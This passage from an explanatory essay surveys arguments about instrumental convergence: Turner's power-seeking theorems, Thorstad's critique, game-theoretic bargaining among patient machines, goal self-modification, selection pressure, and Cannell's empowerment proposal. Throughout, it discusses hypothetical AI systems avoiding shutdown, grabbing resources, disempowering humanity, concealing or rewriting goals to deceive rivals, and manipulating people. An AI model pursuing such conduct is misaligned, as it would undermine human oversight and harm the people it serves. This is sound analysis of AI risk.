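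On its own, this argument shows only that the left door doesn't lose the vote. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds stronger bounds for cases where the larger set of options contains several copies of the smaller one, as it does here.

The conclusion depends on counting each arrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements far more likely than others. Even when rewards are drawn independently at random, the distribution can matter. Turner's thesis includes a case in which switching between two distributions changes which action is more likely to be best.

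### What "power" means

The title of the 2019 paper mentions power, which it defines as the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state s,

Power(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s, γ) is the discounted reward the agent can get from s if it acts optimally, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

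If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n rooms has an average reward of n/(n+1). The left corridor therefore has a power of 0.75 and the right corridor 0.5. A machine that has been switched off also has a power of 0.5, since it still gets the reward of the state it is stuck in.

Power in this sense is how well the agent could do, on average, across many goals, most of which it doesn't have. It doesn't have to involve control over anyone. A clip machine that goes left counts as seeking power even if it then stays in a cupboard forever.

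Agents don't always go where they would have the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. Anything the agent can reach in the long run from the weaker state, it can also reach from the stronger one. But for most goals the stronger state is a detour, and the agent goes there for only a third of random goals.

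### How much patience it takes

Patience matters because of the corridors, which the example has left out so far. Suppose each corridor also has a random reward, which the machine receives for one step on its way to a room. A very impatient machine compares only the corridors, which are equally likely to have the higher reward, while a patient machine compares the rooms. If all the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour the left door rises with γ as follows.

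| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Goals that favour the left door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 73.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 75.0% |

So patience makes agents with different goals behave more alike here, but nearly all of the effect appears by an effective horizon of ten steps, because the rooms are only two steps away. The share never rises above 75%. One goal in four still favours the right door as γ approaches 1 and the horizon becomes infinite.

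For environments without such neat symmetry, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise average reward. These agents care only about the state, or the cycle of states, in which they spend the rest of time. Under most goals, the agent heads for whichever part of the environment contains more of these final destinations. This result covers many more environments, but as in the workshop, average reward doesn't determine the route or the timing. The result therefore predicts the agent's first move only when that move is a choice it can't undo.

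Irreversibility is central to how much power differs between states. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1−γ, or 0.001 when γ = 0.999. Turner's thesis shows that if an agent can always get from any state to any other, every state has the same power at γ = 1, because a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by being in a bad position that it can leave.

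This fits badly with the idea that a patient machine would rush to grow. At γ = 1, the small workshop gives the machine at least as much power as the large one, because the machine can still build the extension at any time. Growing sooner adds to its power only if the opportunity might disappear, for instance because a rival could take the land.

### What remains a conjecture

An agent with γ = 1 is a limiting case, and the interesting agents have γ slightly below 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more power than another at γ = 1, it still does when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question, about which action is *best*, to later work.

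Turner's thesis fills part of the gap by showing that, for almost all reward functions, the long-run destinations that maximise average reward are also those a Blackwell optimal policy leads to. But how close γ must be to 1 depends on the goal. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 1.001 but takes ten steps longer to reach. If the agent gets no reward on the way, it prefers the better room only when γ is above 0.9999. A smaller difference in reward would require a higher γ, so no single γ below 1 is high enough for all goals.

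The thesis also considers agents that are nearly optimal. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, if an action is better for more goals and also leads to more power, both remain true when policies can fall short of the best by a small enough margin. Turner lists the version about long-run destinations as a conjecture. He also points out a weakness in the proven version. It counts the goals for which *some* nearly optimal policy seeks power, but an agent might settle on a different nearly optimal policy that doesn't.

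The boldest conjecture, from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, is that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents when γ is close to 1. The theorems can't establish this because the model doesn't include other agents with plans of their own.

### Agents that aren't optimal

No machine will find optimal policies for complicated environments, which seems to limit what these theorems can predict. Turner and his supervisor Prasad Tadepalli answered in 2022 that a decision procedure need not be optimal, only retargetable. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

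The hall shows why. If a procedure for picking a room treats the four rooms alike except for their rewards, and the rewards are random, then it is equally likely to choose each room. It therefore goes left for three quarters of goals. This is true of a machine that picks the best room or any room with a reward above some threshold, and even of one that always picks the worst room or ignores the rewards and picks at random.

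This makes the result very general, but it also changes its subject. The 2010 claim was that superior intelligence leads agents with different goals to behave alike. In the hall, the perfect maximiser and the machine with the hat go left equally often. A machine needs intelligence only to reach the room it picks. A machine that flips a coin at the doors goes left half the time. Turner compares this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

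His larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts in one of many connected rooms. If an agent is rewarded for the final screen it reaches, most reward functions favour leaving the first room, because most possible screens are elsewhere. But an agent that never finds the way out during training can't learn from rewards outside the room, so they don't affect its behaviour. The tendency to leave appears only once the agent is competent enough to get out.

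Turner later raised a more basic doubt about applying such results to trained systems. In his July 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that rewards in training strengthen whatever computations led to them, and that the trained agent need not want reward at all. If so, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained agents will have. One can reply that the theorems also apply to the goals an agent acquires, and the introduction to Turner's thesis already imagines agents whose learned goals differ from their training rewards. This reply is fair, but it requires finding out which goals training tends to produce.

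### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

People often cite these theorems as support for the view that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they don't support it. He starts by breaking down Bostrom's thesis, distinguishing the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

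In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, Thorstad's concern for others is a large Δ, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose Δ is greater than what it could gain. So the dispute is about how much AI systems will care about people compared with what they could gain by ignoring them. Thorstad accepts that AI systems' values will be somewhat wrong but sees no good evidence that they will be wrong on this scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it acted on its own for months, but it does count against the older idea that a machine would take a one-line instruction literally because it couldn't understand what people meant.

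Thorstad's first objection to the theorems themselves is that they concern the wrong step. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the machine would try. It might stay switched on simply by being useful. The best answer is Bostrom's point that humans may threaten a machine's plans and are certainly made of matter it could use. That is a reason to act against them, but it depends on how much the machine could lose in a conflict and how much it could gain, and neither follows from a count of end states. Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

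Another objection to the counting argument comes from Thorstad, who imagines adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep in many different ways. If a machine can choose between nine rooms and shutdown, the counting method implies that only 10% of random goals favour shutdown. If shutdown is replaced with a Dreamland of 91 states, in any of which the machine can stay, the same method implies that 91% of goals favour Dreamland. If that prediction is right, the problem of shutdown has an easy solution. If it is wrong because a sensible machine would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another, then counting states is a bad method.

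A defender can try to count only the differences that agents care about. Turner's thesis has some results of this kind, for goals that depend on a state's features instead of the state itself. If all of Dreamland has the same features, it counts as a single option again, and an agent prefers one of the nine rooms under 90% of goals. This seems the right way to repair methods that count states, but it requires knowing which features matter to the machine, so it cannot predict behaviour without any knowledge of goals.

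Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent with a particular goal by studying reshuffled versions of that goal. He values helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list of options, most reshufflings would favor a crime. But the length of the list didn't make him any more likely to grow up to be a criminal. A machine with reasonably good training may be just as unlikely to end up with randomly rearranged values.

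Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had tried to answer this kind of objection in 2023. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and showed that under some simplifying assumptions the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. They reasoned that training determines the value of what the agent has encountered but leaves the value of everything else undetermined.

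How much this helps depends on what "open" means. Suppose training has taught a machine to value shutdown at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it then finds new options. If their values are independent, uniform random draws from that scale, the chance that none of them beats shutdown is 39% with nine new options and 0.003% with 99. But if the machine has learned a general rule, such as valuing anything harmful to people below 0.5, and all the new options are harmful, it chooses shutdown however many there are.

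## 2019–2026: Patient agents that bargain and compete

The theorems about power describe an agent alone in its world. If several superintelligences share a world, the best action for each depends on what the others do. A classic result in game theory, the study of such situations, suggests that more patience makes more kinds of behaviour possible, although competition might push the agents towards the same behaviour, whatever their goals.

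### More patience, more possible outcomes

Suppose the clip machine and the staple machine share a power line. At each step, each machine either keeps to its half of the power or grabs more. If both keep to their halves, each makes 3 units of its product. If both grab, power cuts leave each with 1. If only one grabs, it makes 5 and the other makes 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each machine makes more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter both grab, even though each would make more if neither did.

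If the machines meet at every step forever, each can follow the rule "share until the other grabs, then grab forever". Sharing is then worth 3/(1−γ). Grabbing brings 5 once and 1 at every later step, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Sharing is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1−γ) + γ

which means γ ≥ 0.5, an effective horizon of only two steps. At γ = 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and grabbing 14.

But it is also stable for both machines to grab forever, at any γ. If one machine always grabs, the other only lowers its own output from 1 to 0 by sharing. More patient machines can also sustain unfair deals. For example, the clip machine might grab at every second step while the staple machine always shares, with permanent grabbing as the penalty for any breach. The staple machine then averages only 1.5 per step, but that is still more than the 1 it would get if both always grabbed.

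| Arrangement | Average clips per step | Average staples per step | Stable when γ is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always grab | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both always share | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Clip machine grabs at every second step | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Staple machine grabs at every second step | 1.5 | 4 | 0.84 |

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount future payoffs. If the players are patient enough, any possible outcome that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself can arise in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its strategy alone. With more than two players, the proof also requires, roughly, that the others can reward or punish one player separately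 from the rest.

Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that players can rely on noisy public signals instead of seeing each other's actions, if the signals distinguish one player's breach from another's. A meter that shows only the total load on the power line might not meet this condition, because nobody would know which machine to punish.

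If both machines know which step is last, both would grab at that step. Neither then has a reason to share at the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so they never share. But Fudenberg and Maskin also show that in a long finite game, a small doubt about what the other player wants can restore almost the full range of outcomes.

According to Rasmusen (1992), the folk theorem is roughly that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and a precise version has to specify how to calculate payoffs in an infinite game. If the machines maximise average reward, they can fight for a million steps, then share forever, and still average 3.

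So the two machines' goals and discount factors alone aren't enough to predict whether they will share, fight or settle on an unfair deal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggested that cooperation would be a convergent value for agents whose whole world is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The folk theorem counts against this, since permanent fighting is just as stable. A machine can also share without valuing sharing. The clip machine would start grabbing as soon as the staple machine could no longer retaliate.

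### When reputation narrows the range

Patience does narrow the range of outcomes when one long-lived agent deals with many short-lived ones. Suppose the clip machine sells wire to pay for its clips. Each customer buys once and knows what earlier customers received. If the machine delivers good wire, it earns 2 on a large order and 0 on a small one. If it delivers cheap wire, it earns 1 more in each case. Customers place large orders only if they think good wire is more likely than not.

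With a single customer, the machine delivers cheap wire. The customer expects this and orders little, so the machine earns 1. It would earn 2 if it could commit to delivering good wire. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) calls the strategy a player would most like to commit to that player's Stackelberg strategy.

Suppose customers believe there is a 1% chance that the machine is built to deliver good wire every time. A customer who places a small order thinks the chance of good wire is at most 50%. If good wire arrives anyway, the probability customers assign to the machine being built this way at least doubles. Six doublings take 1% past 50%, so a machine that always delivers good wire receives at most six small orders. Its discounted average is therefore at least 2γ⁶ per step, which is 1.06 at γ = 0.9 and 1.99 at γ = 0.999.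 The machine can always choose this strategy, so no equilibrium can give it less, and a patient machine can't remain stuck at 1.

If the staple machine sold wire, it would have the same reason to build a reputation, and customers might not be able to tell either machine from one that valued good wire for its own sake. But the theorem sets a minimum for what the machine earns and doesn't determine every action. The most useful reputation also depends on the situation, and for a machine that guards a mine, it may be a reputation for attacking every intruder.

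The result requires opponents who play only once, see past play, and give some probability to the committed type from the start. Levine and Fudenberg have to modify it when the players don't move at the same time. For example, if distrustful customers buy nothing, the machine can never show them its wire. The theorem also doesn't cover two superintelligences that deal with each other indefinitely, since both are long-lived.

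### Copying the most effective strategy

Agents that compete for resources may behave alike because they copy each other. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes this idea from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, because an extra move never hurts in these games. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

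Christiano assumed that something similar holds for influence over the distant future. If one agent has a good plan for gaining influence, an agent with a different goal can follow a corresponding plan and later use the influence for its own purposes. He wanted to know whether people with AI systems on their side could keep up with AI systems that pursue other goals.

If a hundred machines start with equal resources and can all copy the best strategy equally well, each can expect to end up with 1% of the total. While they compete, they behave much like the two machines that invest first and spend at the end, but their goals don't become any more similar.

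Copying can fail in several ways:

- The strategy may destroy something the agent values. A machine that doesn't need air can pollute it to gain an advantage, but people can't copy this and survive.
- The agent may value early results, so it spends part of its resources while others invest everything.
- The strategy may be too complicated for the agent to understand. This could happen to people who insist on approving each step their AI takes.
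- The agent may have to rely on helpers that don't share its goal and keep the influence for themselves.
- The strategy may work only once, as when the first machine to reach the only mine can keep all others out.
- Rivals may exploit the agent's goal. A machine that cares about people is open to threats against them, but a machine that cares only about clips isn't.

Agents that successfully copy each other don't have to act identically either. If ninety machines are already digging in one valley, the next machine's best plan may be to dig somewhere else.

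### Outgrowing the agents that spend

A selection argument leads to a stronger conclusion. Agents that spend resources on what they value grow more slowly than agents that don't, so agents that spend almost nothing on those things eventually own almost all resources.

This can happen quickly among the machines with logarithmic utility, which spend the share 1−γ of their money at every step. If two of them start with equal amounts, one with γ = 0.99 and the other with γ = 0.999, the first holds 29% of their combined wealth after 100 steps, 1.1% after 500 and 0.01% after 1,000. These figures would be the same whether both machines made clips or one made staples, because selection here depends on patience and not on the final goal.

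This suggests a reply to the fear that competition will eliminate all values except growth. A sufficiently patient agent can see that spending resources now would weaken it later, so it acts as if it cared only about growth until the competition is over, and then spends them. If all the surviving agents do this, competition has no effect on their final goals.

The reply works only if the machine is more than ordinarily patient. The machine with γ = 0.999 spends 0.1% of its resources at each step. Compared with a rival that never spends anything, it has 90% as much after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. A machine that values every clip equally, whenever it is made, can avoid this loss by postponing all its clips. But if the competition never ends, it can't start making them without falling behind. If it keeps postponing, it would follow the same policy as the rival that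 cares only about growth and would never make any clips.

Competition may end, for example if the agents divide up everything within reach and can enforce the division. The clip machine could then safely turn its share into clips. So whether an agent ever acts on the values it has postponed depends on the world as well as on its patience.

### Whether values survive the delay

The reply also depends on the clip machine still wanting clips when the competition ends. By then it may have redesigned itself many times, sent copies to distant places and built successors much more intelligent than itself. Making sure that all of these still want clips could take a lot of resources. An agent that is happy for its successors to have power, whatever they value, can skip these checks.

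Suppose that checking reduces the clip machine's growth from 5% to 4% per step, and that without checks, the earlier example's 1% risk of value change applies at every step. The expected resources devoted to clips then grow by a factor of 1.04 per step with checks and 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395 without. Checking is therefore slightly better for a machine whose goal is clips. But after 100 steps, a line of machines that skips the checks has 2.6 times the resources of one that checks, so it wins the competition even though its goal has probably changed. If the risk were below about 0.95% per step, skipping the checks would also be better for the clip goal.

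Selection doesn't favour complete indifference either. Agents that make successors like themselves have more such successors later, so some intermediate degree of stability may do best. The best degree might be lower where many resources are unclaimed, because speed matters more there, and where new designs are unfamiliar, because they are harder to check.

Software may make it easier to keep values stable. A program can copy itself exactly, and a machine built like AIXI could improve the rest of itself without changing the part that defines its reward. However, today's trained systems have no separate part that clearly contains their goal. Software is also much easier to alter than a brain, so its values have more opportunities to change.

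An agent can stay competitive because it values what helps it compete, or because it is patient enough to act as if it did. Early AI systems may be impatient and inconsistent, as humans are, and selection could then change which values are common. Once very patient agents exist, selection has less effect on values. So a value such as a small concern for human welfare is more likely to last if only a few generations pass before such agents appear.

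### Rewriting goals to get better deals

An agent may also change its goal on purpose. Bostrom mentioned this as a way to win trust, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make it the main subject of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They accept that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in some environment, but they deny that this is true in every environment.

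Suppose the clip machine promises the staple machine a reward for its help. Once the clip machine has received the help, it has no reason to hand over the reward, and if the staple machine expects this, it won't help. The clip machine can solve the problem by changing its goal so that breaking a promise is worse, by the new goal, than handing over the reward. The change is good by its old goal too, because it ends up with more clips than it would otherwise have.

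The machine has to change its goal rather than just act as if it had, because the other machine responds to the goal itself. The change helps only if others can see at least part of the new goal, and only if the machine cares how they treat it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect no such changes from an agent that quickly becomes far more powerful than all others.

A reputation for honesty can sometimes serve the same purpose, though Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to rewrite goals weakens it. A machine that has broken its word can win back trust by changing its goal, so it has less to lose by cheating. Always telling the truth can also be a disadvantage. In one of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. Suppose the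 AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 30 if the fields are raided. An AI that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses 50 on average. An AI that everyone knows might lie loses only 30.

Agents that rewrite their own goals can also become less alike. Miller and colleagues consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents get nothing. Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally with each other and accept $20 from a demanding one. If agents meet at random and keep switching to whichever goal earns more, the population settles at 60% demanding and 40% ordinary agents, and both kinds earn $32 on average. They might all have started as ordinary agents, and each would have earned $50 if none had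 changed its goal.

A series of goal changes can also defeat an agent's original goal. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. The extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips under their shared goal, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without paperclips. It could have protected itself by accepting later changes only if they also served its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

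Miller and colleagues think that all agents might end up with nearly the same final goal if many agents compete for the resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Suppose a share p of each agent's goal is to be an attractive ally or a credible opponent, and a higher p brings more resources. Any agent with a lower p than its neighbours dies, so p rises towards 1.

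This would be a convergence of final goals, which is a stronger result than convergence of behaviour, but Miller and colleagues stress that it is only a possibility. The best goal may depend on which goals others have, as it does with the $100. If similar goals make cooperation easier, the agents may also start to coordinate, which removes one of the conditions. Miller and colleagues argue from examples and do not prove a general theorem. Even in the extreme case, they expect an agent that started out valuing paperclips to keep valuing them to some degree, because it would have built in a limit on later changes to its goals.

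### Which values might survive competition

Competition doesn't always produce a single winning type. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are many species. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. A world with many competing AI systems could stay diverse for the same reason.

Some values may exist because of competition. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat groups whose members fight each other, and loyalty, fairness and anger at cheats help hold a group together. On this view, AI systems that compete with each other might develop similar values.

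Those values evolved in humans under conditions that may not hold for AI systems. Humans can't calculate the consequences of every theft or betrayal, so simple rules such as "don't steal" work better for them. A machine that could calculate them wouldn't need such rules and could cooperate until betrayal served it better. If machines could read each other's code well enough to detect every planned betrayal, they might cooperate without any sense of loyalty. Large differences in power would also reduce the stronger party's need for allies.

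Machines might also merge. If the clip machine has 99% of the bargaining power and the staple machine has 1%, both may prefer to avoid a damaging conflict by creating a single successor that gives clips 99% of the weight and staples 1%. The two would then share a policy and a final goal, but that goal would still depend on their original goals and relative bargaining power.

Even if machines cooperated widely with each other, they might not cooperate with humans. An observer might see them make agreements, form alliances and punish cheats, and still not know whether any of them would help someone who had nothing to offer.

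### Whether intelligence becomes the final goal

In April 2026 the LessWrong contributor lumpenspace drew on the philosopher Nick Land to argue, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, that competition favours more intelligence as a final goal above all others. Omohundro in 2008, and the LessWrong commenter after him, had expected machines to improve their own intelligence as a means to whatever goals they have. lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but denies that a system which keeps improving itself is likely to keep such a narrow goal.

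The argument is that a machine with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, has two burdens that a rival valuing intelligence itself doesn't have. It has to work out again what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to reject improvements that would weaken its interest in paperclips.

How much this matters depends on the size of the burden and the length of the competition. If the clip machine grows by a factor that is 0.01% smaller at each step, it still has 99% as much as its rival after 100 steps, but 37% after 10,000 steps and 0.005% after 100,000. Some burdens may not grow with the machine. Working out once what a paperclip is in a new theory of physics may take about the same effort whether the machine owns a workshop or a galaxy, so this burden would become negligible as the machine grows. Checking every copy of itself is a more serious burden,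 because the number of copies grows too.

lumpenspace also points to humans, who use birth control, build monasteries and study abstract mathematics instead of simply maximising their number of descendants. This is evidence that goals can change as intelligence grows. It is weaker evidence that they move towards a single goal, since people who build monasteries and people who build rockets have hardly converged.

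One reader objected that simple agents that reproduce and mutate quickly could outcompete very intelligent ones, just as ants thrive without much intelligence. lumpenspace answered that ants don't compete with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. lumpenspace considers it a stronger objection that a machine with a narrow goal might win early and stop all further competition. The reply is that such a machine would still have to think hard to detect threats, repair itself and control its successors. That gives it a reason to stay intelligent, but it could do all this and still only want to make paperclips, and without rivals there is much less selection against that goal.

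The post contains no experiment, but it lists results that would count against its view. One would be that more capable AI models keep their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that AIs with quite different motivations could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Similarly, if a patient clip machine and a machine that values intelligence for its own sake both invest all their resources equally well, neither outgrows the other. The second gains an advantage only if the clip machine uses some resources to make clips or to preserve its goal of making them.

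## 2022–2025: Keeping options open as a stand-in for every long-term goal

If patient agents with different goals need much the same means, a helper might be able to plan for them without knowing their goals, by giving them as many options as possible. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, very probably the author of the 2010 claim, proposed this for AI systems meant to help people. His proposal uses a measure of options called empowerment.

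### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treat the world as a channel that carries information from an agent's actions to what it can observe later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits that can get through. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, it is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the resulting state or observation. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one of them provides about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. An outcome counts only to the extent that the agent's actions determine it. A machine that the wind blows into one of four places at random has four possible futures but zero bits of empowerment.

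If nothing happens by chance, Eₙ(s) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Suppose a machine on an empty 5-by-5 grid can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step.

| Steps ahead | Cells within reach from the centre | Cells within reach from a corner | Lead of the centre (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) | 0.74 |
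| 2 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) | 1.12 |
| 4 | 25 (4.64 bits) | 15 (3.91 bits) | 0.74 |
| 8 | 25 (4.64 bits) | 25 (4.64 bits) | 0 |

A machine that maximises empowerment over two steps therefore goes to the centre. With a horizon of eight steps or more, it can reach every cell from anywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any cell. Turner's measure of power can level out in the same way, but it uses reward functions, which empowerment doesn't need.

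The result also depends on where one measures the effects of the actions. If the measure counts only what the machine's own sensors detect, the machine can score highly by standing in front of a mirror, where every movement has a visible effect. Many later definitions therefore use states of the world instead of observations.

### One path for every reasonable goal

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that evolution gave humans drives such as curiosity and the desire for status because these are useful for almost any distant goal. Humans reproduce about 10¹¹ "neural clock cycles" after birth, which is too far ahead for a brain to plan for directly. He argues that the same should hold for planning in general. As the horizon gets longer, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals merge into a "convergent golden path", and maximising empowerment finds that path.

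An AI could then serve people's long-term goals without a detailed model of their values. A selfish AI would maximise its own empowerment, and an altruistic one would maximise people's. Cannell expects the two to make very similar plans at first, and thinks even the altruistic AI should probably begin by improving itself. How soon their plans diverge would depend on their discount rates and horizons. One likely point is when people want to move their minds into computers, which the altruistic AI would support and the selfish one probably wouldn't. He admits that this early similarity is also bad news, because until the plans diverge, people couldn't tell the two AIs apart by their words or actions.

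This is a claim about a shared opening. In the comments he wrote down a stronger one. With γ for the discount factor, it reads

lim(γ→1) f(Σ γᵗP(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ γᵗV(wₜ))

where wₜ is the state of the world at step t, V is the value that the agent's real goal gives to that state, P is a measure of power such as empowerment, and f is a planner that returns the best course of events. The two sums can be very different numbers. What has to agree is the plan: a patient enough agent that plans for power should do the same things as one that plans for its goal. Another version in the thread replaces the single best plan with a sample of futures, in which likely and valuable futures appear more often.

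The same P has to work for every goal in what Cannell calls "a wide class of value functions". If the best plans for clips and staples both match the plan for P, they must also match each other. The class therefore can't contain two goals whose best plans stay different as γ approaches 1. But in the hallway with the two factories, the clip machine and the staple machine take different doors at every γ. To save the statement, one would have to exclude one of these goals, exclude the hallway, or read "≈" loosely enough to allow opposite first choices.

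Cannell refers to "convergence to empowerment theorems" but gives no proof. The theorems of Turner and colleagues, probably the closest candidates, cover most goals, not all. So the limit statement is a conjecture, and it fails in some simple worlds. One can reply that he meant complex, realistic worlds, where almost any agent first has to survive, learn and gather resources. That is a good reason to expect agents to begin the same way, but it doesn't explain why the rest of their plans should be the same.

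He acknowledges that the formula doesn't hold for an agent that wants to die, and that it covers only the long-term part of a person's values. For short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, he would have the AI learn what people like, which is why the title says "almost".

### Goals that use up options

Suppose the clip machine has 100 numbered pieces of wire. It can leave each piece straight, bend it into a clip or bend it into a staple, and it can't undo a bend. While all the wire is straight, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible final arrangements, or about 158 bits of empowerment over a long enough horizon. Each bend removes 1.58 bits, and a machine that has made 100 clips has no options left, so a machine that maximises empowerment never bends a piece. But if the clip machine earns one point for each clip when it is made, it bends all the wire into clips as soon as it can,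 at any γ between 0 and 1.

If the stock of wire could grow before it was used, the clip machine and the empowerment machine would follow the same plan for a while. If the wire could grow forever, a patient enough clip machine would never stop postponing its clips, like the machines with the growing money. Its plan would then match the plan for empowerment, but only because neither machine would ever make a clip.

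Some goals require a single irreversible act. Suppose a machine earns a point for every day that a mine full of radioactive waste is permanently sealed. It may first gather concrete and guards, and while it does, it could look just like a machine built to increase its options. But eventually it has to seal the mine and give up the option of opening it. As with the wrong door in the hallway, the more patient the machine is, the more it loses by following the empowerment plan instead.

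A machine's behavior also depends on whose options it tries to increase. Suppose Ann and Bob are locked in separate rooms, and the only key fits both doors but breaks after one use. Whoever is freed can reach eight rooms instead of one, a gain of 3 bits. Two machines, one with the goal of empowering Ann and the other Bob, would both fetch the key but use it on different doors. If they already had the key, they would act differently from the first step, no matter how far ahead they planned.

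Cannell accepts much of this. His formula works only if P and V are about the same agents, and he writes that identifying those agents "seems like much of the challenge". He even expects two agents with exactly the same final goal to seek power for themselves at first, because each has its own actions and view of the world. They would coordinate almost automatically if they shared a model of the world and could trust each other.

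### A helper that never lets you spend

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, compared changing values to water running downhill to the ocean. Too many rivers lead there, so the water that arrives has lost all trace of its source. An AI that only wants a person to be powerful doesn't care what the person wants power for, and it would oppose any use of that power that reduces it. Steiner expected such an AI to persuade or alter people so that they want power for its own sake. Another commenter described the worry as an AI that wants you to accumulate resources and never spend them.

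Cannell agreed that long-term planning favours saving over spending. He suggested that the AI could discount future empowerment at the same rate as the person it helps, although too much discounting would weaken the convergence he relies on. He also argued that most spending only converts one kind of empowerment into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence.

Discounting doesn't solve the problem for spending that isn't a conversion. Suppose someone has $1,000, and the number of things they could do with it is proportional to the amount. Buying a $100 meal then lowers their empowerment by about 0.15 bits, and if the rest of the money grows at a constant rate, their empowerment stays that much lower at every later date than it would have been without the meal. The meal never adds options, so an AI that counts only empowerment opposes it at every discount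 rate. The AI can approve the meal only if it also knows that people enjoy good food. His proposal to combine empowerment with learned values could allow this, but the AI would then have to learn when people want to stop saving, which depends on their goals.

He has a better argument for cases where nobody knows the goal yet. Human values change over time and errors in modeling them compound, so it makes sense to prepare for many possible values. This gives an AI reason to keep options open while it is uncertain about the goal, but not after the person has decided what to do with those options.

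The commenter who worried about saving also asked how the formula would distinguish between an AI that spends Monday earning money to give the person on Tuesday and one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power from Tuesday on. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would get better results by creating the wealth itself. That makes brainwashing less useful, but it doesn't make the formula count brainwashing as harm.

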